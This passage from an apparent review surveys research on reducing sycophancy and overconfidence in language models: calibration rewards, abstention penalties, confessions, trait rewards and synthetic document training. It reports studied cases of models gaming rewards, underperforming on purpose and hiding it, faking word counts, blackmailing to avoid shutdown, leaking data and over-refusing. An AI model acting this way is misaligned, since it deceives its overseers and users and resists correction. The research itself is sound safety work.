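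Shapira, Cheng and Orgad did not test reward penalties, which might separate the two behaviours better. Mohsin and colleagues tried to separate them by rewarding the model for following the evidence as well as for resisting the user, and the model improved at both by their own scores. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the right answers that models abandon when challenged and the wrong ones they correct, and finds that the balance depends on how much the models can write before answering. OpenAI's sycophancy results for GPT-5 include no comparable figure for how often the model contradicts users who are right.

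## Rewarding calibrated confidence and admitted error

A model that no longer gives in to users can still be overconfident in its wrong answers, and rewards based only on whether an answer is correct encourage this. Several research teams have tried rewards that also depend on how accurately the model reports its uncertainty or failures.

### Scoring the stated confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, answers it, and then states its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

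reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which comes from a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts.

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time. If it states 100% confidence, its reward is 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, an average of 0.20. If it states 60%, its reward is 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, an average of 0.36. A right-or-wrong reward would average 0.60 whatever confidence the model stated.

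If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the average reward. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with this reward on the two tasks they had used to study right-or-wrong rewards. The table compares the results.

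| Training task | Test | Accuracy, right-or-wrong reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, right-or-wrong reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 points | 3 points |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 46 points | 21 points |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics datasets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 26 points | 10 points |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 49 points | 25 points |

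On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR improved calibration over the base model, while the right-or-wrong reward made it worse. The RLCR model's calibration error was still large, at 21 to 25 points, and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question. But its stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with the AUROC on HotpotQA rising from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.69.

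The RLCR prompt also asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, but this instruction did not produce the improvement on its own. When the researchers gave the same prompt to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, its HotpotQA error fell only from 37 points to 34. The RLCR model's error was 9 points even when they told it to skip the analysis.

### When giving up scores higher

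The two parts of the RLCR reward have to be balanced, because too large a penalty for squared error can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the squared error counted double, a model with a 40% chance of being right that honestly stated 40% confidence would average a reward of −0.08. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

The July 2026 paper *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tested rewards for calibrated confidence. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was rewarded for calibration alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. Another reward combined correctness with a doubled squared-error penalty on the model's confidence. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, it lowered accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, from 63% to 53% on easy questions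 and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on one mathematics dataset and hardly changed on another.

Some of the models that gave up answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The paper counts this as gaming the reward. Such an answer is not dishonest, but it deprives the user of a guess that might have been useful.

With the balanced RLCR reward, accuracy on all four datasets stayed within about two percentage points of accuracy with the right-or-wrong reward. However, a reward can lower accuracy even if it gives no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. With one such reward, accuracy on the easy problems of one mathematics dataset was 33%, compared with 53% with the right-or-wrong reward. The paper also describes rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned toward the error that was punished less.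 A developer who wants a more cautious model could therefore punish overconfidence more.

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR can lower accuracy on harder problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen3 8B got 32.8% right after RLCR and 40.0% after training on correctness alone, when both versions had to state their confidence. Calibration error was 22 points after RLCR and 52 after training on correctness alone. On one set of difficult programming problems, accuracy was 26.7% with RLCR and 32.0% without it. But RLCR did slightly better on the three easier mathematics tests, and its average accuracy across all five tests was only 0.9 points lower.

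These losses do not contradict the formula, which describes the best possible model, not how training gets there. Ma and colleagues argue that while a model is overconfident, the parameter changes that would raise its accuracy partly oppose those that would improve its calibration. Their method therefore rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and separately rewards the confidence statement for matching a blend of whether this answer was right and how many of the model's eight attempts at the question were right. A model trained this way averaged 60.8% accuracy on the five mathematics tests with a calibration error of 13 points, so most of the trade-off seems avoidable.

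All these methods train the confidence score that the model states after its answer. None of the experiments shows that the wording of the answer becomes more cautious, and most users rely on that wording.

### Penalties that make "I don't know" worthwhile

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, but right-or-wrong marking never rewards this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model in the prompt how many points it will lose for a mistake.

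Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)k from answering. To make answering worthwhile only when p is above some threshold t, the expected score at p = t has to be zero:

t − (1 − t)k = 0, so k = t / (1 − t)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. (The paper misprints the second figure as 2.) A model that is 60% sure that Canberra is Australia's capital should therefore answer at the 50% threshold, where it would gain 0.2 points on average. At the 75% threshold it should say that it doesn't know, because answering would lose 0.6 points on average.

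Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on the situation. A wrong guess in a pub quiz does little damage, while a wrong dose of medicine can kill. A single model can do best under every marking scheme if it is told the penalty for a wrong answer, because it can adjust its caution to match. If the penalty is hidden, it can't adjust, so a cautious model will score best under some schemes and a bold one under others.

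The proposal is mainly about benchmarks, the public tests that companies use to compare models, and only indirectly about training rewards. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which updates the argument, gives an example of how such scoring can favor guessing. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, even though it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

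They also tested a safeguard on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a company that chose models by accuracy would have a reason to omit the safeguard. Kalai and colleagues propose rewriting existing benchmarks to include stated penalties for wrong answers, because developers give less attention to special tests for false claims.

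The RLCR reward is a weighted sum of the rewards that the abstention penalty gives at different thresholds. Suppose a model faces the same question at every threshold from 0 to 1. Stating a confidence of q is equivalent to answering wherever the threshold is below q and abstaining everywhere else. If each threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), adding up the results from 0 to q gives 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, which are exactly the RLCR rewards. The July 2026 comparison proves more generally that, apart from a fixed bonus for being correct, every reward that encourages both accuracy and honest confidence is a weighted sum of such penalties.

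### Adding confidence to the preference data

RLCR and abstention penalties require questions with known correct answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* instead uses ordinary preference data to try to remove reward models' bias towards answers that state high confidence.

The paper tests two changes to PPO training. PPO-M retrains the reward model on preference pairs with confidence statements added, so that high confidence raises the score of a preferred answer and lowers the score of a rejected one. PPO-C keeps the reward model unchanged but adjusts its scores during training. It compares each answer's score with a running average of earlier scores, then rewards high stated confidence if the answer scores above the average and low confidence if it scores below.

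In tests on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both changes gave lower calibration error and higher AUROC than ordinary PPO, with similar or better accuracy. As a control, the researchers prompted a model to state its confidence during PPO training but kept the original reward model. Its calibration was worse than with either change, so practice at stating confidence does not explain the improvement.

Both methods treat the raters' preference as a sign that an answer is correct. If raters prefer "Yes, Sydney" to a correction, PPO-M will train the model to state high confidence in Sydney. The methods can remove a general preference for confident answers, but they cannot correct for raters who are mistaken or who favor answers that agree with the user.

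### Confessions

OpenAI has tried leaving the main reward unchanged and rewarding honesty separately. It introduced the method in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), and Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported further results in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. After the model answers, a second prompt asks it to report on that answer. The report lists what a good answer should have done, states whether the answer did each of these things, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. A judge model rewards the report only for honesty. Confessing a failure does not reduce the reward for the original answer.

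The judge can be fooled, but the argument for the method does not depend on a perfect judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the automatic tests. Training will then favour the trick. If the model falsely reports success, it might also fool the judge half the time. But a true confession is easy to write and check, because the model can point to the line of code that tricks the tests. If the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time, the model earns more reward by confessing.

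OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whether or not the sentence had 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, reaching nearly 100%.

In later tests on other kinds of misconduct, training made the model more likely to state plainly that it had failed, where before it had often said it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong. But in one test, where the model was told that it would not be released if it scored above 50%, training made it less likely to admit that it had underperformed on purpose. Most of these cases were borderline, with the model admitting to wrong answers but not to the motive.

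Confessions report misconduct but don't prevent it. The model in the counting test kept writing false word counts, which would have misled a user who saw only the letter. Confessions are also better suited to detecting dishonesty than error, because a model can only report what it recognises as a failure. Barak and colleagues found that models confessed less reliably when they had been confused than when they had broken a rule on purpose. A model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital has nothing to confess when it says so, unlike one that agrees it is Sydney while representing Canberra as the answer.

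Developers could use the reports to find answers that deserve a lower reward. But if a confession lowers the model's main reward, training would again encourage the model to hide the failure.

### Rewarding honest conduct directly

Another OpenAI team rewarded good conduct in the main answer. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, had a language model write realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, each with a rubric for judging the reply. Two traits are plainly about honesty, namely truthfulness (claiming no more than the evidence supports) and "metacognitive transparency" (showing one's assumptions, doubts and corrections). A third, pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules, overlaps with honesty. The others include fairness, accepting correction and avoiding needless risk.

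In one of the truthfulness examples, a user cannot find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier and asks whether it exists. The rubric rewards the model for plainly withdrawing the claim and not inventing a replacement.

These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone. On new conversations, the trait-trained model scored 0.54 for truthfulness and 0.47 for transparency, while the comparison model scored 0.37 and 0.32. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 tests built for other purposes, including MASK and Perez and colleagues' test of agreement with users' opinions.

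These gains came from the reward. When the team kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of the ten other tests improved significantly. Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour outside health. On a test where higher scores mean less deception in the model's written reasoning, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.66.

Part of the apparent improvement came from the model refusing more often, which avoids false statements but is weaker evidence of honesty than giving true answers. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. When the team compared only questions that both models had answered, the truthfulness gain remained (0.17), but the gains on two deception tests fell to almost zero (−0.003 and 0.011).

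The team then tried to undo the training by fine-tuning the model to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far its scores, on scales from 0 to 1, fell compared with those of a model trained without reinforcement learning.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
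| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model still learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. This is weak evidence about honesty, because the team did not report truthfulness or transparency scores after the harmful training. Jagadeesh and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison cannot separate the effect of the traits from that of reinforcement learning in general. A fairer comparison took two models that had received equal amounts of reinforcement learning and prompted them to act as bad medical advisers. Average scores on five health tests fell by 0.12 for the trait-trained model and 0.25 for the other.

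### Questions without an answer key

Most of these methods need a known answer or a judge that can recognise a good one. RLCR marks each answer against a reference, so it suits trivia and mathematics. The July 2026 comparison assumes that every question has a definite set of correct answers, and warns that marking errors may affect the model's stated confidence. If a marker wrongly rejects a tenth of correct answers, a model that is always right will learn to state 90% confidence.

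Many requests for advice have no reference answer, such as whether to leave a job or whether a poem is any good. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests treating a long reply as wrong if it contains any falsehood, but acknowledges that counting degrees of error would be more natural. Either method could miss a reply that flatters without saying anything false. The confession and trait rewards can cover such conversations because a model scores the replies, but they then depend on how that model judges honesty. The Meta experiment with written rubrics showed how easily a judge's criteria can end up rewarding agreement.

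One way to get better ratings is to collect them after the user has seen how the advice turned out. A shopper who is told that the cheapest camera has the feature she wants will rate the assistant highly, then change her mind when the camera arrives without it. Liang and colleagues, who ran the marketplace experiment on bullshit, built a training method on this idea, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*, 2025). Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so a language model simulates what is likely to happen if the user follows the advice, and the rater sees the simulation before rating the advice. In simulated shopping, restaurant and course-advice settings, models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones.

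Feedback given in hindsight removes the reward for a false promise only if the outcome exposes it. In a shop, the product's real features determine what the buyer will discover, so the promise can be checked against them. The outcomes of advice about a marriage or a career are harder to simulate, because they may take years to appear and the person never finds out how the other choice would have gone.

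## Teaching honesty before post-training

Agreement penalties, confidence scoring and hindsight ratings all change the reward. Developers can also change the model before preference training, by teaching it during pretraining or midtraining that assistants are honest. If this works, the model will rarely agree with users' mistakes when preference training starts, so there will be less sycophancy for that training to amplify.

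### What a more honest start buys

Suppose agreeing answers score 1 point more than corrections. By the odds formula, training at β = 2 would then raise a model's rate of agreement with false claims to 76% if it starts at 30%, but only to about 7% if it starts at 1%.

Setting the final odds to 1 gives the pressure at which a model agrees half the time:

β = log((1 − p) / p) / gap

Here p is the starting rate of agreement, and the gap is how much higher agreeing answers score than corrections. With a gap of 1, a model that starts at 30% agreement reaches 50% at β = 0.85, while a more honest model that starts at 1% reaches 50% only at about β = 4.6, which is more than five times as much pressure.

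A better starting point makes a model more resistant to the pressure to agree, but it does not remove that pressure. At β = 8, even the model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would end up agreeing 97% of the time. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived removes the pressure but does not change the starting rate.

A model that averages 1% can also do much worse on particular claims. Suppose a model agrees with one of 30 false claims 30% of the time and never agrees with the other 29. Its average is 1%, but at β = 2 it would agree with that one claim 76% of the time. Early teaching therefore has to cover the kinds of conversation in which a model is most likely to agree with a false claim.

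### Reasons to begin before fine-tuning

The odds formula is the same regardless of how the model acquired its starting rate of dishonest answers. Honest examples during SFT could lower that rate just before preference training begins. The case for teaching honesty earlier, during pretraining, depends on whether habits learned in pretraining are harder to change than habits learned in fine-tuning.

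There is some evidence that the effects of earlier training last. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy they measured was already present after SFT, and they recommend considering this when choosing training data at every stage. Huang and Cai cite work on Olmo 3 and Apertus that traced internal directions for personality traits, including sycophancy, through pretraining. Directions from early in pretraining could still steer the models after post-training.

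Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a more general argument in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, comparing a fine-tuned model to a stretched spring. They report that further fine-tuning tends to move a model back towards its pretraining behaviour, and that this happens faster in models that developers have aligned more deeply. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

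Their explanation is based on the sizes of the datasets. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, so they use compression to measure how closely a model fits each dataset. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training on a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that earlier dataset's size. If a model were pretrained on 500 billion tokens and fine-tuned on 4 billion, its fit to the fine-tuning data would worsen on the order of 125 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

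*Language Models Resist Alignment* studies aligned behaviour in general, so its findings apply to honesty only by inference. In its experiments, as summarised in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models trained on more aligned examples did better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on opposing examples.

The proof supports early teaching less than it may seem to. It treats the model as fitting all the datasets together, so the amount of text matters but its order doesn't. By that reasoning, what a model learns from a few billion tokens about honest assistants isn't protected just because it came first. The predicted return to pretraining behaviour also doesn't always happen. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained finished chat models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises,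 and the models' behaviour on a test of misconduct stayed roughly where post-training had left it.

### How synthetic document training works

The web contains many stories about AI systems that lie or turn against people, and far fewer about systems that behave well. Synthetic document training addresses this shortage. Developers have language models write articles, stories and transcripts about how an assistant behaves, then train a model on them with the usual objective of predicting the next token. They hope the model learns what assistants are like and acts accordingly when post-training puts it in that role.

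*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. The process starts from Claude's constitution, the company's account of how Claude should think and behave. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits them into several thousand subtypes. One subtype might be a French podcast known for doubting AI progress. Claude drafts several documents for each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude then rewrites every draft while referring to the constitution.

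The instructions call for a range of tones, including criticism of the constitution, because documents that all praised it would not resemble real text. They also forbid invented facts about the world. Any words a document attributes to Claude must fit the constitution, since the model might copy a bad example.

The same material could be written as chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant explains them. When Anthropic's team compared the formats, models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it than models trained on chats. The formats differed less on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas chats in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach them that assistants make things up. If so, using chats to teach honesty could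 encourage fabrication.

Tice and colleagues generated their documents by giving a language model a specific dilemma, the action an AI system took and the action it rejected, and asking for a document that explained the choice. The documents included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries. Generating about a billion tokens cost roughly $500, which is cheap compared with training a model.

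### Reading about well-behaved AI

To test the effect, Tice and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining for each. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

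The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI system a choice between an action its developers would want and a tempting one they would not want. The researchers call the Second action misaligned. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before post-training and after each had received the same SFT and DPO on Olmo 3's data. The test after post-training included an instruction to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

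| Training text | Base model, covered situations | Base model, other situations | After post-training, covered situations | After post-training, other situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

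Training on documents about good behaviour reduced the base model's misaligned choices from about 45% to 9%. After post-training, the rate was still 9%, compared with 34% without the documents. The improvement was about as large in situations the documents did not cover, so the model had not just memorised the right answers. Removing text about AI helped much less than adding good examples. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reproduced the effect on these questions before using harder tests. It found that documents about good behaviour lowered misalignment and those about bad behaviour raised it.

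After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text (third row). This doesn't fit well with the idea that models simply take on the behaviour they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. Part of the benefit of the good documents might then come from exposure to the subject. That can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the bad documents only near the end of pretraining still chose the misaligned action 42–43% of the time, more often than the ordinary model.

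Some of the questions concern honesty, and a few closely match the pressures of preference training. In one, the AI system notices that confident, authoritative answers earn more reward even when it is unsure. It can keep giving them, or express its doubt and report the problem to researchers. Other questions concern sycophancy or deception, but many are about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The main results combine all the topics into one rate, with no separate score for deception or sycophancy, so readers have to infer the improvement in honesty.

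The test's format limits that inference further, because the model chooses between two written options and the right one is usually obvious. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned system would. A small model that learns to pick the approved option may still tell a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia if the user insists that it is.

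The 34% baseline was also high. Without the added documents, the released Olmo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 8% of the time under the same instruction, and Olmo 3 7B chose it 13% of the time. This suggests that the documents might add less to a well-trained model than to the experimental one, but it cannot show that they are unnecessary, because both released models are stronger and differ in many other ways. The documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

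### Combining documents with examples

Anthropic's experiments used more capable models and a more realistic test. In one scenario, Claude works as an email agent and learns that a company employee plans to shut it down. It also finds evidence that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI characters, then ran SFT on a general set of chats. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

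The blackmail rate fell as the collection of documents grew, and it was still falling at 350 million tokens. The stories were not about blackmail, and many showed only ordinary conversations with difficult users. They described the character's reasons as well as its actions, and some showed it setting boundaries or responding calmly to criticism.

Tice and colleagues had less success with fiction. Their stories about friendly AI companions, some of them rewritten classics such as *Huckleberry Finn*, had much less effect than documents about specific dilemmas. Many of the stories' tokens went to plot and scenery, and the models may have been too small to apply lessons from fiction to the test. Anthropic's stories also followed a constitution, which may have made their lessons more consistent.

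The researchers then checked whether the gains would last through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smaller line. One had only general SFT, and the other three were first trained on the constitution documents. After reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, the versions trained on the documents were still ahead. This is evidence that later training does not necessarily erase the gains. But the tasks rewarded the same conduct that the documents encouraged, so the experiment did not test what happens when training rewards flattery.

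Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and they do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where the training tasks encourage cheating. Their main tests covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. These tests did not measure honesty with users, though a model that refuses to blackmail an engineer may well be more honest with users too.

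They also found that, after training on the documents, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. A model can evidently learn that Claude has certain values without fully treating itself as Claude. Better chat examples did not close the gap, which remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model that correctly describes how an honest assistant would answer may therefore not answer that way itself.

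Anthropic also tried to solve the problem with examples alone. The team generated about 10,000 conversations in which the model faced temptations like those in the test, then kept only those where a language model judge found that the model had behaved properly. Training on them only lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. Selecting the conversations by their scores from the preference model used as the reward model in Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well.

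Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was bad at recognising proper conduct in these situations. Most of Anthropic's alignment training at the time used ordinary chats, without an agent's tools or long tasks. The result is a reason not to use a reward model to pick training examples very different from the data it was trained on. It does not show that the preference model favoured dishonesty, because both it and the judge were selecting for good conduct in general.

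The quality of the examples mattered more than the method of filtering. When the team instructed the model to reason about its values while writing the answers, then removed the instruction before training, misconduct fell to about 3%. In another set, which contained no temptations for the AI, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude rewrote each reply to follow the constitution more closely. Training on only 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1%, compared with 19% when the replies were not rewritten.

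A model could therefore do well on this kind of test without training on early documents. The advice set, which is used in post-training, was about a hundredth the size of the largest document collections. The two results are not directly comparable because the experiments started from different models and reported different averages. Anthropic uses both methods and finds that combining them helps more than using either alone.

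Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, suggest why the combination might work. A set of examples usually fits several explanations, and the model can learn from documents which one its developers intend. To demonstrate this, they trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed a taste for certain cheeses to a preference for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed it to a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. The first copy then favoured affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions in politics.

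Preference data are ambiguous in the same way, since a vote for "Yes, Canberra" could reward either accuracy or agreement. Documents explaining that a good assistant agrees only when the user is right might steer the model towards accuracy. This would apply the method directly to sycophancy, but the cheese experiment tested only matters of taste and political opinion, and it trained models to imitate example responses, whereas preference training would use comparisons between responses.

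The larger experiment again tested whether an agent about to be replaced would misbehave. The documents totalled 41 million tokens and discussed a model spec (a written description of intended behaviour) covering self-preservation and loyalty to goals. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on simple conversations that followed the spec. The figures below are average rates of harmful actions, such as leaking company data.

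| Model | Before either stage | Examples with written reasoning, no documents | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the combined result. With the documents, the models needed between a tenth and a sixtieth as many fine-tuning examples to reach a given level. But on Qwen3, the advantage disappeared when the team used many more examples that included written reasoning, because both methods then brought misconduct close to zero. A developer with plenty of good examples may gain little from the extra stage, at least on a test this easy, though none of these figures measured honesty.

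The content of the spec also mattered. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules, and 2% when the spec explained the reasons behind the rules. A rule such as "be supportive" leaves similar room for flattery, so it might be worth explaining in the spec why support should not include false agreement.

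In *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits and then on chats that displayed them. They did not mainly credit the documents for the results, and found the chat stage effective at making the traits hold in unfamiliar situations.

### How early to begin

Most of these documents came late, after a model had already been trained on nearly all its text, so developers can revise them without repeating months of pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that late documents could work nearly as well as documents spread throughout training. When they added 500 million tokens of these documents in a short extra stage after midtraining, the base model chose the misaligned action only 0.9% of the time. After post-training the rate was 9.4%, compared with 9.3% for the model trained on about ten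 times as many documents from the beginning.

Adding the documents late produced a much better base model, but post-training removed most of that advantage. It multiplied that model's odds of a misaligned choice by about 11, while hardly changing the odds for the model trained with documents throughout. A base model's score is therefore a poor guide to how the finished assistant will behave. The relevant starting rate for the odds formula is the rate after SFT.

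Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, argue for starting at the beginning of pretraining. They added short comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents, written in the first person as the assistant the model was meant to become. Each comment judged the preceding text by the principles of a constitution. Half the selected text was harmful, and half was a random sample of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a percent of the training mix.

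The main models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Some had the comments in their training data throughout pretraining, some only in midtraining, and others not at all. The midtraining group was trained on the same comments as the pretraining group, so comparing the two isolates the effect of timing better than if the amount of material also differed. All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 300,000 conversations rewritten in the voice of the intended assistant.

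On a set of moral dilemmas unlike the training material, early comments reduced risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with no comments, and by 19 compared with late ones. Late comments didn't reduce risky choices, but they did make the models harder to trick into answering harmful requests. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantage of starting early was only about 4 points, which suggests that small experiments may underestimate this advantage.

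This study comes closer to measuring honesty. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Reporting them counts as truthfulness, and hiding them so that patients keep the drug counts as deception. Across the dilemmas, models with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. The ranking is based on the probabilities that models assigned to prepared options, because models of this size often hedged or refused when writing freely. It shows a preference for truthful actions, but not whether the models would correct a user's mistake or report their own confidence accurately.

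The disagreement with Tice and colleagues about timing may come from differences in the training material. Their documents described AI systems in situations close to the test questions, and a model might learn such material quickly at any stage. The comments, by contrast, had to teach general principles that the model then applied to unfamiliar dilemmas. The form of the text also matters: in the smaller models, third-person comments did little to improve adherence to the constitution, although the documents in the other studies often described AI from the outside.

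The extra benefit of early comments also depended on suitable SFT. It disappeared on the dilemmas when Minder and colleagues used the original answers from public datasets instead of answers in the intended voice. Models did retain some of what they learned in pretraining, though. For each of five articles of the constitution, the researchers removed every example that cited it from the SFT data. Models with early comments still cited the missing articles at 21% of their usual rate, while models without comments never cited them.

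Further training on chemistry texts weakened every model's values, but those with early comments stayed ahead. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples reversed most of the loss. Post-training used only SFT, without preference training or reinforcement learning, so no model was rewarded for agreeing with users.

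## Whether early training withstands opposing rewards

Training a model on documents about honest assistants helps users only if the effect lasts through the rest of training. The experiments that found lasting effects mostly used later training that rewarded similar behavior or was unrelated to it. Preference training may instead reward agreeing with a user's mistake. Several teams have since given document-trained models further training that was unrelated to what the documents taught or worked against it, and the effects often faded.

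### Reasoning training on a larger model

Tice and colleagues tested fairly small models on questions that resembled their documents. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI repeated the training on a model similar to its o4-mini. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of the documents in which AI systems behave well, another on documents in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden the documents' effect.

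On the original questions, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the earlier study. In chat, they no longer ranked in that order. One chat test used real ChatGPT conversations, selected because models tended to deceive the user in the final turn. A second model checked the tested model's reasoning for deception. On this test and four others, the copies trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same. The copy trained on good behaviour did better at resisting blackmail, but the one trained on bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

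Both copies did at least as well as the copy with no documents on every chat test. The researchers suggest that the documents may have helped by making AI misconduct more prominent to the model, however the stories ended. This would also fit the odd result in the original study, where documents about badly behaved AI reduced misaligned choices after post-training.

In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. The copy trained on good behaviour did best on a test of whether it would falsify logs and worst on one that involved verifying long documents. Further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the training documents did, and it improved them on every chat test except blackmail. The advantage from the training documents therefore faded, even though the later training did not make the model less honest by these measures.

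A researcher on the original study replied that the team had made the documents in about three days to answer a narrow experimental question. The researcher noted gains on some agent tests that the documents had targeted more directly, and predicted that better documents would do much more. The objection is fair, since OpenAI tried only one set of documents and its result can't settle whether the whole method works. But the benefit of better documents is still a prediction, and the same set that failed to carry over to chat produced the striking results on written questions.

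### Helpfulness training and coding training

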